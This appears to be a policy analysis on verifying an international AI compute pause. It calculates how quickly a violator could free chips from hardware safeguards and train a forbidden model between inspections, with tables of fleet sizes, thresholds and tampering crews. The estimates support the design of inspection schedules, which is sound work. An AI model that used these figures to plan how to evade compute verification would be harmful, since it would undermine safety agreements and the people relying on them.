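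Recent frontier models also seem to have needed less compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the total includes post-training and calls the news really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. Even at 3×10^26, a violator could train the model about three times before reaching an inspection limit of 10^27.

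A very low threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that checks on known chips don't weaken as the threshold falls, though they become more expensive because more owners could break the rules. Hidden sites, however, become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks much like any other building with air conditioning.

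### Defining the limit by time

A September 2026 proposal would set the permitted level of AI capability low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to dangerous AI. Dangerous here means able to improve itself without human help or to help someone carry out a biological attack. The approach is modeled on the Iran deal, with its one-year breakout time. The target is deliberately generous, so that slow institutions would still have a year to react if the estimate were badly wrong.

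This approach accounts for the violator's head start from the outset. It also allows for the possibility that progress speeds up, since better models help researchers build their successors. The last fifth of the distance to a dangerous capability might then take less time than the fifth before it, so a permitted level that looks safe in itself could still be too close. The authority could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or allowing fewer chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it could order developers to delete their most capable models.

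The author estimates that current AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement, and therefore suggests deleting some of the leading models immediately. But openly released models are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. Deletion could therefore add at most six to eight months, and limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay.

The main difficulty for chip inspectors is that the two to three years include research as well as training. A violator might spend most of that time developing methods on permitted chips and only the last month training on tampered ones. The breakout time would then be three years, but the compute breakout window in the timing condition would be one month. A scheme that defines its pause this way still needs a separate figure for threshold compute.

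### Whether anyone can measure the distance

An authority enforcing such a pause would need to know how capable the permitted models are, how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and how fast a secret project could advance. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues' scale ranks models in a plausible order, but they concede that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. Nobody knows which score would be dangerous.

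Even if the gap were known, the time needed to close it would be very uncertain. Suppose the permitted models were 0.9 units short of dangerous on that scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year, which would close the gap in about three years. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so it could take as long as nine years or less than two.

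The pace can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a related index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. It also needs benchmark scores, which a secret project would not publish.

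Researchers disagree about the causes of recent accelerations too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* noted in November 2026 that progress in OpenAI's models and in Anthropic's sped up once each, about a year apart, and asked whether large-scale reinforcement learning explained both. The more common explanation for Anthropic's later speed-up is that AI agents now help with the research. If that is right, a violator with a strong model would have a faster research team as well as a better starting point.

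Access to a company's internal data is of limited help in measuring how much AI is speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the report was published. Anthropic had agreed to the assessment, and a government hiding a forbidden project would presumably reveal far less. Testing the models directly is also becoming less reliable, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting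 harder to measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which developers can measure precisely. Kaplan objects, among other things, that pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of what reinforcement learning adds, and that limiting loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so an inspector couldn't compare the figures directly.

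Nobody can currently measure how far away dangerous AI is precisely enough to base an inspection schedule on it. Compute is a cruder guide to danger, but inspectors can count chips and calculate how much training those chips could have done. A planner can still start as the proposal does, by asking how much further training would make the strongest available model dangerous. Suppose experts put this at 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, and the figure has to last a year before anyone revises it. If the compute needed falls sixfold in that year, the planner should set threshold compute at 1.7×10^23 FLOP, the amount a violator would need by the end of the year. Covering the top of Ho and colleagues' range would require a threshold of 2×10^22 FLOP, which would shrink the example's 60-day breakout window to little more than a day.

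## Calculating how quickly tampered chips could do the training

Once planners have chosen a threshold compute, they can estimate the compute breakout window by dividing that figure by the amount of training the tampered chips could do in a day:

B = X / (N × a × u)

X is the threshold compute in FLOP, and N is the number of tampered chips. The term a is the number of operations one chip could perform in a day at top speed, and u is the utilisation, the share of that speed used for training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) used the same relationship to calculate how many chips a violator would need to finish a run in a given time.

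### Estimating the terms

N should include every governed chip that the owner could tamper with and connect, whatever the chips are used for today. A company that uses most of its chips to serve customers could stop serving them for a month and use those chips for training instead.

The value of *a* depends on the chip and on how precisely it stores numbers. Shavit puts Nvidia's H100 at 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 8.64×10^19 a day. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a top speed twice as high for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models violators who use H100s in the faster 8-bit mode, so planners shouldn't assume violators would stick to 16 bits.

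Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. For a large run, 40% is a reasonable starting point, which gives an H100 about 3.5×10^19 FLOP of training a day. Planners could refine this figure using the owner's permitted runs, if a safeguard that counts operations has recorded how much work the same chips did before they were tampered with. Shavit cautiously assumes 100%. The figures below assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. For H100s, full utilisation with 8-bit numbers would make the window one-fifth as long, so these assumptions can overstate it by a factor of five at most.

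### The window for different fleets

The table uses 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. The last column is for Nvidia's newer GB200. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026) counts 110,000 of these chips as equivalent to 278,000 H100s, so each one performs about 2.5×10^15 operations a second.

| Threshold compute | Tampered chips | Window with H100s | Window with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 290 days | 116 days |
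| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 60-day window in the earlier example is for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and about 48,000 H100s. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could complete in only seven hours. Shavit lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3.14×10^23 FLOP, and 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat that training in a little over two hours.

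Planners can also rearrange the formula to find the largest fleet that leaves a chosen window. For a window of at least 90 days at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an owner could have at most about 32,000 H100s or 13,000 GB200s. At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the limits would be about 320 H100s or 130 GB200s.

Newer chips also shorten the fleet tampering time, if each takes as long to tamper with as an older chip. Forty thousand GB200s can do the work of 100,000 H100s, so the owner's engineers have 60,000 fewer safeguards to defeat.

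### How many chips a violator would free

Tampering with more chips shortens the training but lengthens the tampering, so an owner in a hurry would choose the number of chips that minimizes the total time. Suppose the engineers can tamper with 1,600 H100s a day and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. With 48,000 chips, tampering takes 30 days and training takes 60, for a total of 90 days. With 68,000 chips, each stage takes just over 42 days, and the owner finishes on day 85. Beyond that number, each additional chip adds more time to the tampering than it saves in training.

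If the owner waits until the last chip is free before starting to train, the total is shortest when the two stages take equally long. It is then

F + B = 2 × √(X / (k × a × u))

where k is the number of chips freed per day. This matters most for very large fleets. A planner who assumed that the owner of a million H100s would free all of them first would calculate 625 days of tampering and three of training. The same owner could reach the threshold in 85 days by freeing 68,000 and leaving the rest alone. Planners should therefore use this minimum for F + B whenever the fleet is larger than the owner needs, or a shorter time if the owner can start training before the last chip is free.

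### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Adding chips raises training speed by less and less as a fleet grows, because some of the work has to happen in order. Thousands of chips can share one batch of text, usually millions of tokens (word fragments), but they have to adjust the model's weights after each batch before they start on the next. The formula leaves this out, so in it ten times as many chips always finish in a tenth of the time.

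A larger batch gives more chips something to do and makes each adjustment more accurate, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula for how much one step improves the model:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + s / b)

Here b is the batch size, and s is a number that depends on how noisy the training signal is. When b equals s, a step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91%, so the chips do ten times as much arithmetic per step but still need more than half as many steps. A violator with spare chips might accept some waste. For example, doubling the batch size from s would cut the number of steps by a quarter but use 50% more compute.

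As a model improves, s rises, so later stages of training can use larger batches efficiently. This helps a violator who starts from a capable model, because they could probably use large batches from the first day.

Network bandwidth is another limit. When several groups of chips each train a copy of the model on part of the batch, they have to combine their adjustments after every step. Each group receives roughly two numbers for every weight in the model. Adding groups reduces each one's share of the arithmetic but hardly changes the amount of data it receives. Memory bandwidth imposes a similar limit inside each chip. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so it sits idle if engineers divide the work into pieces that are too small.

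Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips when bandwidth is the bottleneck. Ten times as many chips would then train about five times as fast, so limited bandwidth slows a rich violator but doesn't stop them.

Communication delays are harder to overcome. Sending even a tiny message between two chips takes about a microsecond on a fast network, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication (the basic operation in training) on Nvidia's older A100 chip. These delays hardly matter today, because a typical multiplication during training takes at least a millisecond. But once a fleet is so large that the delays take up most of each step, adding chips doesn't make training faster.

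Failures also become more frequent as the fleet grows. If each chip interrupted the run once every five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every four hours, and one on a million chips about every two and a half minutes. Engineers regularly save the weights so they can resume from the last copy, but a run that stops every few minutes would make little progress unless its software could keep training without the failed chips. Rahman describes a 2026 method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that can tolerate partial hardware failures. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave failures out of their calculations and expect them to be a real but probably manageable problem at the scale of a million chips.

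Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because the model has to write an answer, one token after another, before the training software can score it and adjust the weights. If answers are 30,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each round takes at least five minutes. A thousand rounds in sequence would take three and a half days, however many chips were used. Developers can shorten this by having some chips write new answers while others update the weights, but the model then learns from answers written by a slightly outdated version of itself.

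An inspection schedule shouldn't depend on this waiting time. A violator who already has a strong model might need relatively few rounds, and could use untampered chips to generate many of the answers. Rahman also notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate sites than pretraining is.

### The shortest feasible run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published estimates of these limits in November 2024. For a three-month run on H100s with an ordinary data-centre network, they calculated that utilisation starts to drop significantly above about 2×10^28 FLOP. Above about 2×10^31 FLOP, delays make a three-month run impossible at any level of efficiency.

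The same formulas can give the shortest time for a smaller run of 10^26 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a common rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its weights, which gives about 910 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens in each batch, training takes 4.6 million steps. Their simplified model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block needs four multiplications in sequence per step. They allow nine microseconds for each multiplication and its communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds and the whole run takes at least 4.6 hours.

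Under that rule, the size of the model and the amount of text grow together, so a run with a hundredth of the compute needs a tenth of the steps and a tenth of the time. The table shows the results for all three thresholds. The second column gives the shortest run before an ordinary network begins to reduce efficiency, and the third gives the shortest run on a network fast enough that only delays matter.

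| Threshold compute | Efficient, ordinary network | Efficient, very fast network | Minimum at any efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 days | 14 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 days | 4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 15 hours | 1.4 hours | 27 minutes |

These limits leave most of the earlier table unchanged. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days because there are too few chips to finish sooner, and the network has little effect. The limits matter in the rows with a million chips. At full utilisation, about 180,000 H100s could finish 10^26 FLOP in the six days shown here. If efficiency starts to fall at that size, increasing the fleet to a million chips would make training only three to four times as fast, instead of five and a half. If utilisation starts at 40%, the million chips would then need four or five days, compared with 2.9 in the earlier table. The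 simple formula is much less accurate at 10^24 FLOP, where it gives 42 minutes, well below what even the very fast network could achieve efficiently.

All these times are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their compute limits could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, or about 3 to 10 in time. Some of their assumptions also favour inspectors. A violator who could use batches twice as large without waste would halve the minimum time, and a tenfold cut in delays, which they consider perhaps the most that current technology allows, would reduce it tenfold. Their analysis is two years old and covers the H100 and earlier chips. A planner can reasonably use it to replace an estimate of minutes with one of hours, or three days with five, but it gives no reason to expect a window of months.

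### The largest data centres in late 2026

Data centres contain many types of chip, so Epoch AI measures their size in H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100. Epoch AI ranks these five sites as the largest by compute. The last column applies the formula at 40% utilisation and doesn't account for any slowdown from the network.

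| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, used by OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 3.8 days |
| Pryor (Google) | 637,000 | 4.5 days |

Colossus 2 may be larger than this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, puts it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under two days by the formula. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 and 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. Even at the lower estimate of its size, Colossus 2 could match GPT-4's training compute in about 13 hours and GPT-5's in under two days, if its network were fast enough.

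The H100 column of the earlier table is therefore realistic in every row. Epoch AI's data include more than two dozen sites due to have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Two sites have the equivalent of a million H100s. xAI's *Our gigafactory* describes an earlier cluster of 200,000 H100s as a single interconnected system, so a run on 100,000 chips needs no new kind of network.

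A site with a million GB200s is still some way off, since that would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents, but a company can own a million advanced chips in total. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that SpaceXAI was nearing 1.44 million GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator.

A site's capacity is an upper estimate of what one training run could use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out that a data centre can run many jobs at once or be split between users, and Epoch AI's definition of a single site includes buildings that may not share a network. But an owner who plans to cheat can cancel other jobs and lay cables between buildings, so inspectors should count the full capacity unless they can check that the chips cannot work together.

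There may also be larger sites that outsiders haven't found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its survey covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Inspectors with a complete register of chips would have better figures.

Counting only the largest site could also underestimate N, because a violator can train one model across several sites. Rahman describes the DiLoCo family of methods, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their results. This needs far less bandwidth than combining them after every step. Rahman's simulations include clusters of 16 H100s connected by ordinary 100-megabit internet. Two such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP within two years at about 80% of the efficiency of a single site, using $1.6 million of hardware.

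The method is much less effective for a large run on tiny clusters. Reaching the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP on one site would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion of hardware, and the resulting model would be only as good as a well-designed one trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The violators in Rahman's analysis are also slow, with up to two years to finish.

An owner with several large declared data centres has a much easier task. Rahman cites a study that found it technically feasible to link 23 large sites with 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable for a single training run. Inspectors calculating the window should therefore add up the chips at all sites controlled by the same owner, or by a government that can direct several owners.

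These figures will soon need updating. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI projects that Google will have a site with 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027 and that Meta will have one with 3.7 million by January 2028. At this growth rate, the window at the largest site for a fixed compute threshold shrinks to about a third of its length each year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the window for that capability would shrink about twentyfold a year until limits on batch size and communication slowed the decline.

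## Checking whether real training runs leave inspectors months

The largest training runs on public record each took about three months, but inspectors may have much less time to catch a violator. Developers choose how long to train, and a violator could choose a shorter run. The breakout windows calculated in the previous section are often only days long.

### How long developers train

Epoch AI lists training times for notable AI models published since 2010. Six of the listed models used more than 10^25 FLOP, and all six took between 89 and 104 days, although the largest used about 30 times as much compute as the smallest. Smaller runs vary much more in length. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, while OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, took 296 days.

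Epoch AI found that training times had risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 in a narrower dataset of 38 language models, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. The six largest runs don't follow this trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, trained for 95 days. At 1.4-fold a year, that would have grown to about 180 days by February 2025, but xAI released Grok 3 that month after a 90-day run.

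Epoch AI's list includes only two language models from 2025 and none from 2026. The best-documented run of 2026 is much shorter. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says the company pretrained its MAI-Base-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, using about 8,000 GB200 chips. Failures and slowdowns took up 51 hours, or 10% of the total. *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes, infers from this that pretraining took 510 hours, or 21 days. The model uses 35 billion of its trillion weights for each token. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, the run took about 6.2×10^24 FLOP.

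Microsoft's chips ran at about 20% utilisation, half the 40% assumed in the previous section. At 40%, the run would have taken about ten and a half days. Microsoft gave up some speed so that it could reproduce any run exactly, but a violator might not care about reproducibility.

The next table estimates when some of these runs passed two possible thresholds, assuming that each trained at a steady pace.

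| Model | Released | Training compute | Run length | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 days | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | 180 days | 47 days | not reached |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | February 2024 | 3.9×10^24 | 21 days | 5.4 days | not reached |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 days | 2.3 days | 23 days |
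| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 days | 6 hours | 2.6 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7×10^24 | 133 days | 49 days | not reached |
| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 6.2×10^24 | 21 days | 3.4 days | not reached |

Falcon-180B and MegaScale used almost the same compute, but one run took nearly nine times as long as the other. Grok 3 trained for three months, but would have passed 10^24 FLOP on its first day and 10^26 FLOP on day 26. A 90-day run gives inspectors 90 days only if the compute threshold is as large as the run's total compute.

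### The longest run worth doing

Developers stop training after a few months, even though a longer run would get more compute out of the same chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) treats the length of a run as a choice of starting date. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods.

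Suppose the deadline is a year away, and chips and methods together improve 4.1-fold a year. A run that starts now does 12 months of work at today's efficiency. A run that starts in three and a half months has only eight and a half months left, but it does about 1.5 times as much work each month, which is equivalent to 12.8 months at today's efficiency. A run that starts in nine months has three months left and does the equivalent of only 8.7.

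With a deadline T years away, a wait of w years and a growth rate g, the work done by the deadline is proportional to

e^(g × w) × (T − w)

This is largest when the training time, T − w, equals 1/g, whatever the deadline. If several things improve at once, their growth rates add up. Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly improvement factor, so the longest sensible run, in years, is

L = 1 / (ln(hardware) + ln(algorithms) + ln(spending))

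Spending matters because a developer whose budget is growing can buy more chips by waiting. Rahman estimates that the computing power a dollar buys is currently growing by a factor of 1.37 a year, algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, and spending on frontier training by a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which sum to 2.67. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.

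| What improves during the wait | Yearly factors | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.37 | 38 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.37 and 3 | 8.5 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending | 1.37, 3 and 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| The same, with faster algorithmic progress | 1.37, 6 and 3.5 | 3.6 months |

Epoch AI leaves out spending because it believes developers can add newly bought chips to a run already in progress. Using a slightly lower figure for hardware, it gets a limit of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). If runs kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 each year, they would reach that limit around May 2027, give or take two years. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so developers who could no longer extend their runs might buy more chips instead, which would shorten breakout windows.

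The last row of the table uses the more recent estimate of algorithmic progress from Ho and colleagues, which may itself be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of this. But if methods are also improving faster, a long run makes even less commercial sense than the table suggests.

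### How well the model fits real decisions

A student project in 2023 tested the model on 95 past training runs. The longest lasted six months, which was within every version of the limit except the strictest, 5.4 months. But the developers didn't seem to be making the trade-off that the model describes. On average they used a chip design two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power they got for their money. Longer runs also didn't generally use worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, as would be expected if developers were giving up better hardware to gain time.

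New chip designs arrive every year or two rather than continuously, so postponing a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, an open AI research group, told the project that they gave little thought to waiting for better hardware.

Sevilla and colleagues anticipated some of this. They argue that their model can hold even if developers don't calculate the ideal length, because many companies start runs at different times. In any quarter, the company whose run is closest to the ideal length will probably release the AI model trained with the most compute. This is a reasonable defence of the limit as a claim about market leaders, but it is little help in predicting how long any particular company will train.

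Commenters on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* objected that developers routinely save their progress and can resume training later, even with improved methods. A developer who can upgrade during a run has less reason to keep it short. Sevilla and colleagues later added a case in which developers add new chips as their budgets grow but keep the same methods. With their original growth rates, this raises the limit on run length from 6.5 to 10.2 months.

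Competition may influence run lengths more than any of these calculations. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that considers six weeks a large sacrifice has good reason to stop training once further improvement is no longer worth delaying the release.

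### How a violator would choose

A violator also has to weigh the risk of being caught, because every extra week of training is another week in which inspectors might arrive. Shortening the run reduces the compute achieved less than proportionally. In the model above, a run half the ideal length still achieves 82% of the maximum compute by the deadline, and a run a quarter of the ideal length achieves 53%.

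The owner of a large fleet has a further reason to keep the run short. In the model, developers buy chips for the run, but Sevilla and colleagues note that developers who rent them have a strong incentive to wait until close to the deadline and then train very briefly on many more chips. A data-centre owner who plans to cheat is in much the same position as a renter, because the owner already has the chips. Diverting 100,000 chips from customers for a week costs only that week's revenue, which is far less than the price of buying them.

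A violator with few chips may instead train for longer, particularly if an international agreement has slowed progress, because there is less to gain by waiting to start. Rahman considers a pause under which hardware improves by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%. The longest sensible run is then 740 days. At 40% utilisation, about 3,900 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, and 39 could reach 10^24.

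Rahman sees reasons for such a violator to go faster or slower. A long project gives informants, intelligence agencies and inspectors more time to discover it, but a fast one needs more chips, money and sites, which are harder to hide. Rahman expects some violators, including those training the most capable models, to use most of the available time.

Inspectors should nevertheless set their interval by the fastest run possible on a fleet. On a quarterly schedule, they would visit a site about eight times during a 740-day run, giving them several chances to find the tampered chips. If tampering took 30 days and training another 29, both could fit between two visits. Slow runs are mainly a danger on chips that inspectors don't know about.

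### The work before the final run

The comparison so far covers only final training runs, but developers do a great deal of computing beforehand. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate how much three companies spent on the runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
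|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. If a violator had to do a similar amount of work on tampered chips, a 29-day final run would imply four to ten months of computing in total. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than FLOP, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments. This matters less for inspectors, since spending roughly tracks how long the chips are occupied. A more serious objection is that much of the money went to other projects, so no single model needed all of it.

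Little of this work has to happen on tampered chips. Microsoft tested design changes on a series of smaller models before committing to a large run. Most of its architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens for each active weight. At that ratio, training a model of any of the four smallest sizes takes less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft would start requiring approval. Sixteen H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft, could do it in about two weeks. The draft would restrict this research, but inspectors checking seals in a large data centre wouldn't see it. The research counts as preparation time, so it doesn't give inspectors any extra time to respond.

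A violator who already knows a good recipe could skip most of the experiments. Judging by the table, a complete recipe would save roughly 77% to 90% of the research compute. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. But the owner of a large AI data centre may not need to copy anyone. If the owner is a leading developer, or a government with access to one, it already has a working recipe.

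A better recipe can also shorten the final run. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run took about half as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, so 10,000 H100s could complete it in around 11 hours. If such a recipe leaked, the breakout window for the same capability would shrink immediately, even with the same number of chips.

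Failed attempts could delay a violator further. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, a 2022 language model, in which engineers reported that they couldn't train for more than a day or two without failures that needed manual repair. In its 2026 run, Microsoft lost only 10% of its time and made no manual changes to the training settings. But it had already developed several generations of the model and completed an earlier run on 30 trillion tokens, with about two-thirds as much compute. A strict agreement would forbid such practice runs, so an inexperienced team might lose weeks. Engineers who had done large runs before the agreement would still know how, so planners shouldn't count on them failing.

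Work after pretraining takes time too. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but post-training, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can now use significant amounts of compute. Inspectors can add this time to the breakout window only if the pretrained model would be harmless without the later stages, because otherwise the violator has a dangerous model as soon as pretraining ends.

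### The argument from long runs

People who want to rely on long runs can point out that AI companies compete fiercely, so they already have strong reasons to hurry, and they control some of the largest fleets in the world. Yet each of the six largest runs in Epoch AI's list took at least 89 days. A violator would face the same technical problems and would also have to free the chips from their controls first, keep the project secret and manage without the manufacturer's help. If the forbidden model needed as much compute as a frontier model, and the owner had no more chips than a frontier developer would use, about 90 days would be a fair estimate of the window. In the earlier example, where tampering takes 30 days, confirming a finding takes 10 and stopping the run takes 20, any inspection interval under 90 days would then be short enough.

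The argument that training runs leave inspectors months fails when a fleet can reach the compute threshold in much less than three months. Developers choose a run's length and then use as much compute as they can afford, whereas a violator only has to reach the threshold. Fleets are growing quickly and the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, so the time needed to reach it should shrink. Microsoft's 21-day run used six times the compute at which MIRI's draft would ban training, and its chips were equivalent to less than 2% of those at Colossus 2, the largest known site.

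The record also comes from a period without inspections, when no company had a reason to finish a run before a particular visit. Once visits are scheduled, an owner with enough chips can plan a run to finish between them. A schedule based on past run lengths would therefore change how long runs take.

These objections outweigh the case for relying on long runs, unless the agreement also limits fleet size. Under the limit of about 32,000 H100s calculated earlier for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the window lasts at least 90 days even if the owner hurries. Without such a limit, planners should calculate the window from the chips and the threshold, and use real runs to check their assumptions about utilisation and failures.

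If the calculated window is three days instead of 60, the longest workable inspection interval in the example falls from 60 days to three. Even that three-day interval depends on the assumption that the owner needs 30 days to defeat the safeguards on enough chips.

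## Estimating how long a safeguard holds

When the breakout window is only three days, nearly all the time inspectors have to act comes from the fleet tampering time, which is how long the owner needs to free enough chips from the safeguard. In the example, confirming a finding and stopping the run take 30 days together. If the owner could free enough chips in 27 days, no inspection interval would be short enough, because the response alone would use up the 30 days available.

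Attackers' preparation time mostly determines when a fleet becomes vulnerable. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last about three years and that a new generation arrives about every two years. If the manufacturer fixes old weaknesses in each generation, attackers have to start again. A safeguard that takes a year to defeat would then protect a new chip for the first third of its working life.

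### Counting chips, hours and teams

If someone has to work on each chip separately, a simple estimate of fleet tampering time in days is

F = N × h / (m × w) + d

N is the number of chips, h the hours of work per chip, m the number of teams working in parallel and w the hours each team works per day. The last term, d, is downtime, when nobody is freeing chips because of waits for transport, testing or reconnection.

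Suppose an owner wants to free 48,000 H100s, each chip takes two hours, and 200 teams work 20 hours a day in shifts, with six days of downtime. Then

F = 48,000 × 2 / (200 × 20) + 6 = 30 days

This is one way to arrive at the 30 days in the running example. All the inputs are assumptions. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost a state. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs, assuming two people per team and three shifts a day.

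| Work per chip | 10 teams (60 people) | 100 teams (600 people) | 200 teams (1,200 people) | 1,000 teams (6,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 126 days | 18 days | 12 days | 7 days |
| 2 hours | 486 days | 54 days | 30 days | 11 days |
| 8 hours | 1,926 days | 198 days | 102 days | 25 days |

The estimate should use the time per chip that a practised team needs on a production line, which could be far less than the researchers who found the method needed for their first chip. Failed attempts add time. If the teams ruin one chip in five, they have to work on 60,000 chips to free 48,000, and the 24 days of work in the example become 30.

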